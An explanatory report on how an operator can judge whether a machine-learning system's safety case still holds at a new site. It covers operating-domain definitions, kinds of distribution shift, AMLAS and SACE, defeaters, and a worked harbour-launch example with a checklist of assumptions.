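# Judging in the Field Whether a Machine-Learning System's Safety Case Still Holds

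## What an assurance argument claims and how a new place can undo it

An assurance argument is a structured set of claims, evidence and assumptions meant to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers set it out in a document called a safety case or assurance case. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025) that standards for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control require one. Many systems now up for approval contain a machine-learning (ML) component, a part that learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

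The operator is the person who uses such a system and decides where to use it. This may be a ship's officer, a ward manager or a military commander, who usually knows little about machine learning. Sooner or later the operator wants to use the system in a new place, and has to judge whether an argument that someone else made about a different place still holds.

### The parts of an argument

Safety cases spread after disasters such as the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the rail crash at Clapham. Before then, operators mostly showed safety by meeting the regulator's construction codes. Afterwards, according to Kelly's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003), the people who build and run a system had to argue for its safety themselves. In the safety cases Kelly had reviewed, a common failing was hundreds of pages of analysis, such as diagrams of how faults could combine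 into an accident, with little explanation of how it related to the safety objectives. In Kelly's view, a safety case needs evidence to support its claims and an argument that explains how the evidence does so.

Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs (2022), writing for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, give the example of a claim that an electrical product is safe. The product is safe if the electrical hazard is under control, which requires an undamaged power cable, which in turn requires adequate insulation. A claim that isn't broken down any further needs evidence, such as a test report on the insulation. The argument also depends on assumptions about the place of use, namely that the user has experience and that currents stay below a certain level.

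If the product is used in a workshop with stronger currents, the test report is still accurate, but it no longer supports the claim. Passing the insulation test was evidence of safety only under the assumption about currents, which doesn't hold in the workshop. Nobody has shown that the product is dangerous there, but there is no longer an argument that it is safe.

This is why definitions of a safety case specify where the system will operate. The definition on the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* page limits the judgment of "safe" to one application and one operating environment. Kelly writes that "Context-free safety is impossible to argue" and invites the reader to try arguing that a house-brick is safe. The same applies to ML components. According to a NASA (2024) presentation, they may be safe in one system and unsafe in another.

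### A launch that changes harbour

In an invented example, a harbour launch carries a camera system that warns the skipper of small vessels. The developer trained and tested it in Port A, and the safety case claims that it misses no more than 1% of vessels that come within 500 metres. The evidence is a test on Port A recordings that the developer had kept out of the training data. The stated environment is a harbour in daylight, with visibility of at least 2,000 metres and traffic of craft under 12 metres long. The safety case also assumes that small craft elsewhere look more or less like those in Port A, which seems so natural that hardly anyone would write it down.

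The owner then moves the launch to Port B. Port B has more haze, and people there fish from wooden canoes, which Port A lacked.

A real detector gives some idea of how demanding 1% is. Romanov, Hadjipieris and Dimitriou (2026), in *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection*, trained one for a camera about 100 metres above Ayia Napa Marina in Cyprus, using 220 hand-labelled images picked from 40,718. On unseen images from the same camera, the detector found about 90% of the vessels. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a launch's camera records many images of an approaching boat, while the Cyprus test scored each image separately. The detector sometimes missed vessels in extreme sun glare and larger vessels of a type absent from its training images. Romanov and colleagues leave to future work whether the approach carries over to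 other marinas.

### Operating conditions, training data and model scope

Three things are easy to run together here, and the decision about Port B depends on keeping them apart.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which the developer designed the system. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions include weather, geography, time of day and traffic (FAME, *Operational design domain*, 2025). The launch's ODD is its stated environment of daylight, 2,000 metres of visibility and short craft. BSI (2023), the British standards body, calls the real conditions at the place of deployment the "target operational domain" and warns that some of them may lie outside the ODD.

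The training distribution is the range and mix of cases in the data from which the model learned. It depends on what the cameras happened to record, so it can be narrower than the ODD, which a developer writes in sentences. For example, an ODD that includes "craft under 12 metres" covers many boats that the cameras in Port A never recorded.

Model scope is the set of inputs on which the model is right. The idea comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. If f(x) is the model's answer to an input x and Ω(x) is the correct answer, the scope is every x for which f(x) = Ω(x). Each model has its own scope, so retraining changes the scope even when the task stays the same. Nobody can determine the scope from a specification, because checking whether an input is in scope requires the correct answer.

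A model's training distribution and its scope overlap a good deal, but each includes inputs that the other doesn't. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with a model that sorts small photographs into ten kinds of object. It was right on 93.7% of the original test pictures. When they brightened the pictures by a factor of two, accuracy fell to 80.4%, at a factor of three to 55.2%, and at four to 37.9%. Even at the highest setting, the model was right on more than a third of pictures that look nothing like its training data, while it was wrong on about 6% of pictures that look just like it. It is also hard to say at what brightness the pictures stop being "like" the training data, so any threshold is a matter of choice.

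### Three ways for the system to fail

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) shows most of this in one picture. A large region W stands for everything the system could meet. Inside it lies the ODD, marked C. The model covers a region M, which approximates C but does not cover all of it, and M has holes, marked B. The paper's example is a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese road sign falls outside C. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images falls in the part of C that M does not cover. A road sign falls in a hole in M if the model failed to learn it because the developers tuned training for the best overall score.

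In the harbour, haze that cuts visibility to 800 metres puts the launch outside the ODD. The system may still work well there, but the safety case gives no reason to expect it. This is the easiest failure to anticipate, because a skipper with a visibility report and the safety case can spot the mismatch without knowing anything about the model.

A wooden canoe on a clear morning is a harder case. It is under 12 metres long, the light is good, and every other stated condition holds. But no training image showed such a boat, so the 1% figure contains no information about it. To discover this, someone has to know what was in the data or try the system on canoes, because the ODD doesn't show it.

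The model also misses some grey inflatables passing in front of the harbour wall, even though Port A's recordings contain hundreds of them. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review of computer vision at sea, lists overlap between ship and shore among the things that make detection less stable, along with small distant targets that occupy few pixels. The 1% that the claim allows already includes such misses, but at the rate they occurred at Port A. A harbour with longer walls and more inflatables will produce more of them.

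Writers differ on whether to call this last kind of failure "out-of-distribution" (OOD). Hodge and colleagues use the term for the holes in M as well, because the model never properly covered them. More commonly, an OOD input is one unlike the training data, and the inflatable resembles that data. This matters in practice because a score of how much a picture differs from the training data gives no basis for a warning about the inflatable.

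The picture also slightly understates where a model works, since a model can be right well outside M, as the brightened photographs show. Hodge and colleagues accept that an out-of-distribution (OOD) input need not be unsafe, but write that a safety case that assumed a particular domain cannot guarantee safety outside it.

### What can change between two places

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a system meets in use and the cases in its training or test data. Moving a system to a new place is a common cause. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, the weather and the road layout all differ. Shifts are usually classified by whether the change is in p(x), how often each input x turns up, or in p(y|x), which answer y is right for a given input.

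Haze changes only p(x). A dinghy looks paler in haze, but it is still a dinghy. This kind of change, in appearance but not meaning, is called covariate shift. In *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions*, Feng, Peng and colleagues (2026) came close to isolating it. They rendered the same simulated sea scenes at eleven levels of visibility between 300 and 4,000 metres, with the vessels and camera angles fixed, and ran a detector trained on real footage from Singapore. Its accuracy fell as visibility fell, and since only the haze had changed, the haze was responsible. Because the haze was simulated, the experiment is evidence for the direction of the effect at Port B, but is little guide to its size.

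Canoes are a kind of object that was absent from the system's training data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines semantic shift as the appearance of classes that training did not include. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fox shown to a model trained only on cats and dogs, which cannot classify it correctly because "fox" is not among its possible answers. If the launch's system answers only "vessel" or "no vessel", it can still classify a canoe correctly, and the canoe would then strictly be a covariate shift. The label matters less to the skipper than the fact that nobody has measured how well the system detects canoes.

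Satellite radar provides a possible parallel. *xView3-SAR* (2022) analyzed the winning models in a competition to detect fishing vessels. Small vessels seemed harder to detect in the Adriatic than elsewhere, even though the training data included Adriatic scenes, perhaps because more boats there are not made of metal. If that explanation is right, some local differences come from the physics of the sensor, and more local data may not fix them.

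A shift can also happen when the objects and weather are all familiar and only their proportions change. *Change is Hard* (2023) calls this subpopulation shift and points out that a model with high overall performance may do poorly on rare groups. The overall error rate is the average of the groups' error rates, weighted by each group's share of the traffic. Suppose that in Port A 90% of vessels are motorboats, of which the system misses 0.5%, and 10% are rowing boats, of which it misses 5%. The overall miss rate is 0.45% plus 0.5%, or 0.95%, and the claim holds. In a harbour where 40% of vessels are rowing boats, the same system with the same miss rate for each type misses 0.3% plus 2%, or 2.3%, of all vessels. The claim now fails by a wide margin, although each picture would have looked ordinary in Port A.

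*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) proves the general version. The effect depends on how far the proportions move, how much the groups' error rates differ, and whether the move is towards the harder groups. With two groups, the effect is the change in share times the difference in error rates, here 0.3 × 4.5 = 1.35 percentage points. A harbour with a smaller share of rowing boats than Port A would improve the figure.

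Finally, the right answer can change while the picture stays the same. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls a change in p(y|x) concept shift, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that it can arise where people define classes relative to some frame of reference. For example, a raft of lashed oil drums might be a mooring float in Port A, where the system is right to ignore it. In Port B, people fish from such rafts and the harbour rules count them as vessels, so the system is wrong when it ignores the same raft there.

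Researchers don't use these names consistently. Tamang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in the relation between input and answer, which others call concept shift. Hodge and colleagues use "label shift" both for new classes and for changes in how often old ones occur. An operator who finds one of these terms in a safety case is better off asking what changed and what stayed the same.

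### Why the decision falls to the operator

The developer may not be able to settle all this in advance. Port A's developer, for example, had no reason to film canoes. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* warns that completely defining the operating context could be intractable for a system in a complex open world. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States holds that normal testing cannot cover every context in which an autonomous system might have to decide, and that commanders need some other assurance for situations unlike the tested ones.

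So somebody at the new site has to decide. *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Coronado and colleagues, 2024), a presentation from a US Navy research centre, states that commanders will determine whether ML models are employed. One question it proposes for a commander is "Is the environment within the distribution used for training?" This is a good question, but it is hard to answer because it requires knowledge of both the site and the training data. The skipper in Port B knows when the canoes go out and how the haze sits on the water in the morning, but has never seen the training data. The developer knows the data but not the port.

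*Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that a commander cannot judge in real time whether an ML system's outputs deserve trust, and must therefore be able to trust them blindly on the strength of a transparent development process. The premise is plausible, since a person who could check every output would hardly need the system, but the conclusion goes too far. The skipper can investigate whether Port B resembles Port A in the respects that the assurance argument relies on, which is a separate question from whether a particular warning is correct. This can be done beforehand, without hurry, and mostly with knowledge that only someone local has. A transparent development process cannot replace that work, because the process ended before anyone considered Port B.

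The skipper does need a plain statement from the developer of what the argument takes for granted. Methods for producing one include AMLAS, from Paterson and colleagues, for ML components, and SACE, for whole autonomous systems. The University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* (2022) introduced SACE.

Using that statement, the operator lists the argument's assumptions as conditions to check and compares the site with the stated operating conditions. The operator then runs a trial on local cases, during which nobody acts on the system's output. After reviewing any OOD warnings, the operator decides whether to use, restrict or withhold the system, and later checks whether that decision still holds.

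## Turning the argument into conditions that can be checked on site

To use a safety case somewhere new, the operator has to find each statement that could be true in one place and false in another, and reword it as something a person can look at, count or ask about. For example, no one on a quay can check the statement "this system is safe", but a skipper can check whether haze hides the breakwater, or whether the camera sits as high on the mast as it did in the tests.

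Much of a safety case does not need to be turned into site checks. If the camera's housing kept out spray in Port A, it will do so in Port B. Goodenough writes in *Using ACs as a Decision Aid* that after a change to a system, an assurance case can help show which of its parts are safe to reuse. The same question applies when the system moves to a new place. Goodenough also treats developers, trained users and naive users separately when looking for interface errors, so a new crew counts as a change even if the launch stays where it is.

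It is useful to write the result as what software engineers call a contract. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends listing the assumptions under which a learned component should work, such as sensor quality and environmental conditions, next to the properties its output should then have. For the launch, the contract is "if A1, A2, … and An all hold, the system misses no more than 1% of vessels within 500 metres". The paper points out that such a contract documents what the developer expects but doesn't guarantee that the system will meet those expectations.

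### What AMLAS makes the developer write down

AMLAS, from Paterson and colleagues, takes the developer through six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developer produces documents and part of the safety argument. The argument's top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements "in the defined environment", so the description of that environment is the first thing to read.

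The requirements also depend on where the system is used. In the worked example, a self-driving car must recognise stop signs, and one requirement is that its detector finds any sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. To set a distance like this, the developer has to assume a top speed for the car and a worst case for its braking on bad roads. On faster roads the car would need more room to stop, so 80 metres would be too short even if the detector worked as well as before.

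The developer then lists the conditions under which the detector must perform. In the example these include rain and fog from "none" to "high", sun glare, and signs that are damaged or half hidden. This is close to what an operator needs, but "medium fog" is hard to apply on a jetty until someone defines it as a visibility distance. The verification stage has a similar problem. Paterson and colleagues show an example plot in which performance drops below the requirement once simulated fog passes a setting of 0.5. The developer must then argue that real fog will stay below that setting, and an operator should ask what visibility in metres it corresponds to.

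The data records can change how one reads the list of conditions. In the example, the developer requires British road signs but has images from Germany, and removes the signs that don't apply in Britain. This doesn't show whether the images include signs found only in Britain. Heavy rain was also too rare in the images, so the developer added synthetic ones. Someone who read only the list would assume that real recordings covered "high" rain.

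The last place to look is the deployment assumptions log. It lists the hardware, sensors and software libraries the developer expects, the inputs the model is likely to meet, and how to detect that the component has left its safe scope. An operator who can get only two documents should ask for this log and the environment description.

Describing an environment requires people who know it. One team applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that defining the scope and safety requirements was a significant challenge, and that clinicians had to work them out with ML developers and safety engineers. If another hospital later adopts such a system, the ward manager there will not have taken part in those discussions.

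### What SACE adds about leaving the domain

SACE has more guidance than AMLAS on what happens when the stated conditions stop holding. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, ask the developer for an operational domain model, which for cars is usually called the ODD. They warn that the model can be too coarse or too detailed. For an office robot, "wall" is too coarse because some sensors can't detect a translucent wall. For a shuttle bus, "people" hides the difference between children and adults. Too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable, so the developer has to choose which distinctions to include. The launch's "craft under 12 metres" is too coarse in the same way as "wall", because it leaves out what the craft are made of and how high they stand out of the water.

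In a SACE argument, the developer claims that the system is safe inside its defined context and remains sufficiently safe outside it. Six activities support the second claim. The developer describes what the system may meet outside the context and looks for hazards there, with help from people who know those surroundings. The developer then shows that the system detects the boundary and examines how control passes between machine and human when the system crosses it. Finally, the developer chooses a strategy that minimises risk outside the boundary, demonstrates that the system follows it, and assembles the results into an argument.

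Recognising the boundary is hard. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow, and can't tell when sleet has become snow. A boundary can also have gaps. Because of the data available for training, a tumour detector might be valid for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85 but not for those in between. Often the system has to use a stand-in for the real limit. A car, for example, might treat its fast wiper setting as the sign of too much rain. The stand-in should be conservative, so a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h might work to a limit of 12 km/h.

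A skipper can use the same trick. Nothing on the launch measures visibility, so the skipper has to judge whether it is still above the 2,000-metre limit. If the chart shows a chimney 2,300 metres from the berth, being able to see it from there means visibility is above the limit, with 300 metres to spare. The check only works for that direction and that moment, so someone has to repeat it as the haze moves.

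Handing control to a human is a common strategy when a system is outside its domain, but Hawkins and colleagues are wary of it. They cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. They also describe a ship that navigates itself in wide channels and hands control back to the crew in narrow ones, when the crew may not be ready. The launch's skipper is already steering, which helps, but a skipper who has come to rely on the warnings still needs time to look up and find the boat.

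SACE has limits for this purpose. It covers work done before deployment and is written for engineers and assessors. Hawkins and colleagues also accept that a developer can analyse only the outside conditions somebody has imagined, and add that the people who judge a risk acceptable are often not the people who bear it. In Port B, most of the risk falls on fishermen in canoes, who have probably never heard of the safety case.

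### Questions for the person in command

Lange and colleagues turn AMLAS into questions for commanders. They first ask whether the environment lies within the training distribution, then how it differs, whether other arguments allow for the differences, and whether additional data could validate the use.

The order is useful because a "no" at the start doesn't settle whether the safety case holds. Port B has canoes, so it lies outside the training distribution. But suppose the canoes go out before dawn and are back on the beach by eight, and the launch runs from nine. The schedules then provide another argument, which covers the difference without new evidence about the model. If the canoes stay out all day, the skipper needs recordings of canoes.

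Lange and colleagues also ask whether the developers worked rigorously enough for the confidence that the mission requires, whether extra steps or monitoring could raise that confidence, and whether insufficient rigour undermines any part of the AMLAS argument. A commander can't answer these questions alone, and the slides contain no method for doing so. The commander should pass them to the developer or an independent assessor and expect a written answer.

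### Defeaters as a checklist

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its support might fail. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) included defeaters in a set of argument templates that the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory. They distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. Evidence that the launch's system missed three of the last hundred boats would be a rebutting defeater for the 1% claim. The absence of canoes from the test recordings is an undercutting defeater. An operator can find many undercutting defeaters at a desk, before the system runs at the new site.

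Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops with experts from defence and industry, and tabulated the defeaters along with possible remedies. Many of them need only a change of wording to become questions about a site:

- The data is not representative of the real world. (What is here that wasn't there?)
- The trials missed critical situations. (What is the worst hour of the week in this harbour, and did anyone test something like it?)
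- The system leaves its permitted conditions and nobody detects it. (Who would notice, and how soon?)
- The data drifts over time. (What changes here with the season?)

Some of the remedies are operating restrictions or changes to what the system is claimed to do. Bloomfield and colleagues stress that risk owners and end users must be told about these limits, for instance through training.

Their report also includes a calculation that shows how much the benefit of extra sensors depends on their failing independently. If five sensors each detect 90% of objects and fail independently, a majority vote detects 99.1%. But if an object never appeared in the training data, all five may miss it together, and the vote is then no better than a single sensor. Adding a second camera to the launch and feeding it to the same model therefore does little to reduce the risk of missing canoes.

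An operator can't count on a safety case to list its defeaters, because the team that wrote it may not have recorded them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) draws on only six safety arguments from a search of two decades of publications, and notes that many papers with partial assurance cases mention no defeaters. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 12 of the 19 practitioners interviewed had used defeaters.

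*Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes a stronger version, the countercase, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. A skipper can do this informally by imagining that the launch has just run down a canoe in Port B with the system switched on and silent. The skipper then writes down the three or four most likely explanations and looks for the part of the safety case that rules out each one.

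### How well people read these arguments

No published experiment seems to have tested how well a ship's officer or a ward manager reads an assurance argument. The nearest evidence comes from specialists and from other kinds of risk document.

Specialists' safety arguments contain mistakes that a reader can catch. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases, judged the frequency of logical fallacies to be significant, and found common themes among them. Three cases are too few to give a general rate.

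Confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already believes, is an obvious possible explanation, because people who write a safety case set out to support the system. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that cases written as a paperwork exercise tend to be produced after the fact and to suffer from this bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether an argument's notation influences its structure. The software company BlackBerry QNX sees some evidence that Goal Structuring Notation, the box-and-arrow diagrams used in AMLAS and SACE, leads to confirmation bias, since the analyst starts out looking for an argument that the system is safe. But the analyst would have that motive in any notation, and all these sources concern the people who write safety cases rather than those who read them. It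 is only a reasonable guess that an owner who has already paid to move the launch will read with the same bias.

Training may reduce confirmation bias. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, by Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, reports this effect in an experiment with most of the national risk analysts in one European country.

The evidence on layout is better. *Model comprehension for security risk assessment* describes an online experiment in which 61 professionals, with nine years' experience on average, answered questions about security risk assessments presented as tables, diagrams with text labels, or diagrams with icons. Readers of the tables found more of the correct information than the other groups, and more of what they reported was correct. Diagrams with text labels worked better than diagrams with icons alone. Security assessments aren't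 safety cases and these readers weren't novices, so the experiment only modestly supports giving a skipper a table, but the evidence for giving a skipper a diagram is weaker.

### The launch's assumptions

Here are ten assumptions behind the 1% claim, worded for Port B. The last two are marked because no operator can check them.

| Assumption | Who can check it | By what observation | When | If it fails |
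|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is daylight and visibility is at least 2,000 metres | Skipper | A landmark at a known distance, or the port's visibility report | Before each trip and during it | Ignore the system's silence and post a lookout until the haze clears |
| Traffic consists of craft under 12 metres | Skipper or harbour master | Port traffic records | Before use | The 1% figure doesn't cover the longer craft; watch for them by eye |
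| Small craft look like those in Port A | Skipper and developer together | Photographs of local craft, which the developer compares with the training data | Before use | Try the system on the unfamiliar craft before relying on it |
| Easy and hard types of craft occur in Port A's proportions | Skipper and developer together | A week's count by type, set against the developer's miss rate for each type | Before use, and again each season | Recalculate the overall miss rate |
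| "Vessel" means the same thing | Harbour master and developer | Harbour rules, set against the instructions for labelling the images | Before use | Watch by eye for anything the system ignores by design, such as fishing rafts |
| Camera, mounting height and lens are as in the tests | Skipper or fitter | A tape measure, the part number and a look at the picture | Before use; lens daily | Correct the fault, or ask for tests with the new arrangement |
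| The software is the version that the developer tested | Skipper | Version number on the screen | Before use and after every update | Ask for the argument for the new version |
| A warning at 500 metres leaves time to act | Skipper | A timed approach at local speeds | Before use | Slow down, or don't rely on the warnings |
| The developer kept the test recordings out of training | **No operator**; an independent assessor can | Inspection of the data records | Before use | The 1% figure has no support, even in Port A |
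| The model learned what boats look like, and not what Port A looks like behind them | **No operator**; the developer can in part | Tests with other backgrounds | Before use | Misses may rise for no reason visible from the launch |

The timing of warnings is easy to overlook because it depends on conditions outside the model, such as boat speed. Suppose Port A has a speed limit of 6 knots and Port B has none. Two boats approaching head-on, each at 6 knots, close a 500-metre gap in about 81 seconds. At 15 knots each, they close it in about 32 seconds. The system may detect just as many boats in Port B and still be much less useful there.

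Two of the checks require the skipper and the developer to combine what they know, so a phone number for the developer is more useful than another chapter of the safety case. If the developer has gone out of business or won't answer, the skipper can't test the assumptions behind those two checks any more than the marked ones.

For the marked conditions, a skipper can only ask who checked them. AMLAS requires the developer to keep the collection and management of verification data independent of model development, so the developer should be able to name someone. A local trial can also expose the consequences of a failure, since a model that learned Port A's background will probably do badly in Port B. A good result in a small trial wouldn't be enough to show that the conditions hold.

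If the skipper is 95% sure of each of the ten assumptions, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%. That is a reason to check first the assumptions that are both doubtful and easy to check, which in Port B are those about the haze and the canoes. The 60% figure isn't an estimate of danger, because in practice some assumptions would fail together, and a failed assumption doesn't always mean a missed boat.

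### When the supplier hands over no argument

Some suppliers offer only a brochure with an accuracy figure. If the figure comes from a standard public set of images, it has little bearing on Port B. Bloomfield and colleagues think such results help show that the software is of good quality, but are unlikely to support a claim about how it performs in a specific application.

The operator then has to ask for the pieces of an argument one at a time. One source of questions is *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network. One of its objectives is "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated", which becomes the question of what the system does when it meets something new. The club admits that its objectives still have a stronger basis in theory than in practice, but they will do for a conversation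 with a salesman. For the launch, the questions might be these:

- Where, when and with what camera did you make the recordings?
- Which types of craft do they show, and roughly how many of each?
- How many vessels did the system miss, by type and by visibility, on recordings that you didn't use for training?
- In what conditions do you know that it fails?
- What will the skipper see or hear when the system meets something unfamiliar, or when the camera fails?
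- Who outside your development team has checked any of this?

A supplier who can answer most of these questions has an argument but hasn't written it up. The operator can put the answers into a table like the one above and ask the supplier to sign it. "We don't know" is an acceptable answer to some of the questions, because it tells the operator what to test. Refusing to describe the recordings is worse, because without a description nobody can compare them with Port B.

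Whether a missing argument should stop the owner from using the system depends on what else would catch its mistakes. If the skipper keeps a lookout who stays as alert as before, the launch is about as safe as it was without the system, even when the system misses a canoe. The owner can then reasonably use the system and gather evidence. If the owner wants to remove the lookout because the system is there, the safety of the people in the canoes would depend on a claim that nobody has supported. Where developers can find no practicable controls, in the design or for the operator, Bloomfield and colleagues list two options: deploy in a limited capacity to gain confidence, or consider not deploying if nobody can show that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Nobody can show that when there is no argument and no lookout, so the launch should keep its lookout or stay at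 the berth.

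## Comparing the site with the stated operating conditions

An operator can check the ODD with less help than any other part of a safety case, because it is a list of conditions with limits. For each condition, the operator looks up the limit, measures or observes the condition at the new site, and records it as "inside", "outside" or "unknown". Without the "unknown" option, the operator is likely to record anything they couldn't establish as "inside".

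*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) expresses each limit as an attribute, a comparison sign and a value. For the launch, one limit would be "visibility ≥ 2,000 metres". A separate function gives the attribute's actual value at a given time and place. The site is inside the ODD if every comparison is true whenever and wherever the system will run. A look from the quay at noon covers only one time and place, so much of the work is choosing when and where to look. In Port B, that means checking both the berth and the far end of the route in the early morning, when the haze is thickest.

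### How developers describe operating conditions

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, and includes any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. ASAM, an association that writes standards for automotive development, notes that this definition describes the conditions the developer intended the system to handle. It calls the real conditions the operational domain, and expects the two to differ in most cases.

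ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), lists attributes in three groups. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as roads and signs. Environmental conditions include rain, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself. Each attribute divides into finer ones. If a car can handle only light rain, the developer should state a limit of 2.5 mm an hour, because an ODD that lists only "rain" includes every kind of rain.

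ISO also requires an objective measurement for every attribute and says drivers and dispatchers should be able to understand the limits. Besides the target operational domain, it defines a current operational domain, which is the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. The owner compares the ODD with the target domain before moving the launch, and the skipper compares it with the current domain on every trip.

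In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning to ask for an operational domain for the whole system and an ODD for the part that contains the ML model. Getting from one to the other is hard, and Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on it. The distinction is useful on the water too, because a launch may be seaworthy in a swell that tilts the horizon further than in any of its detector's training images. An operator should therefore ask whether a stated limit describes the vehicle or the model.

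Safety cases sometimes cite old editions of these documents. J3016 dates from April 2021 and is technically equivalent to ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is under review. The 2020 edition of the British document PAS 1883 contained the road taxonomy, which fed into ISO 34503. BSI made the 2025 edition a guide to applying the ISO standard. ASAM (2025) has released OpenODD 1.0.0, a format that lets software read an ODD. EASA issued a newer concept paper in June 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September the agency had yet to respond to comments on its first proposed AI rules, published in November 2025.

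All of these documents are for roads or aircraft, so the launch's developer had to draw up its own list.

### Conditions that the list leaves out

ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything at a site. How to record something the ODD doesn't mention depends on the convention its writer followed. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes restrictive definitions, which include only what the writer named, from permissive ones, which include everything the writer didn't exclude. Mistaking a permissive ODD for a restrictive one makes the reader too cautious, but the opposite mistake is dangerous because the reader will treat conditions the writer never included as part of the ODD.

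*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) mixes the two. An attribute is outside the ODD if the ODD doesn't mention it, but if the ODD does mention it, all its sub-types are inside unless the ODD narrows them. An ODD that lists tractors therefore includes tractors of every colour and power unless it specifies, say, green ones under 200 kW. ISO has a similar rule for the sub-attributes in its own taxonomy.

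The launch's ODD lists "craft under 12 metres" and doesn't mention canoes. A canoe is a kind of craft, so the agricultural rule puts it inside the ODD. But hull material could equally be treated as a separate attribute, and since the ODD doesn't mention it, the same rule would put a wooden hull outside. The result depends on a drafting choice that nobody consciously made, which doesn't show whether the system detects canoes. The skipper should write "unknown" and ask the developer whether any recordings show such a boat.

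The list doesn't include canoes, so an operator who works only from it won't reach this question. The check therefore needs a second pass that starts from the site. The skipper spends a few hours on the quay writing down whatever appears in the camera's view, then looks for each item in the ODD. ISO's three groups make reasonable prompts, even in a harbour: what is fixed, what is in the air, and what moves.

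### Who can observe each condition

An assessor can check some conditions by measurement. A satellite receiver gives speed, a light meter gives brightness in lux, and a landmark at a known distance gives a bound on visibility. In their study of a car that parks itself, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance divide fog into five bands, from visibility of at least 1,610 metres down to less than 60 metres. With a table like that, different observers would all place haze that cuts visibility to 800 metres in the middle band.

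Other conditions need a person's judgment, such as how cluttered the background is or how badly the sun glares off the water. Two skippers may disagree about what "cluttered" means, so the skipper can ask the developer for pictures of an ordinary view of Port A and the busiest view in the test recordings, and compare them with photographs of Port B. Counting the moored boats behind the traffic is crude, but two people will get nearly the same number.

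Nobody on site can see the images' statistical properties, which may matter to the model. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, study a system that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They calculate each picture's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and quantity of edges. A skipper can tell that a morning is dull, but not that the entropy of the camera's pictures is outside the range of the training data. The skipper can at best record an hour of video in Port B and send it to the developer. If the developer won't analyse it, the entry stays "unknown".

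### Monitors that check the ODD automatically

An ODD monitor is software that checks sensor readings against the stated limits while the system runs. Dario and colleagues built one for the runway system. Its ODD requires a runway with distinctive markings, fully visible in the picture, in clear daylight with no fog or rain. The aircraft must also be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone is defined by six ranges, including a distance to the runway of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of no more than 10 degrees to either side. In operation, the monitor would read the aircraft's position and attitude from its instruments and, if any value was out of range, reject the picture before the detector processed it.

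Rules like these are easy to inspect, and Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify them. Applying the rules also showed that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training pictures, about 64%, lay inside the cone, and the researchers removed the rest. An operator can ask a developer what share of the training data fell within the stated operating conditions.

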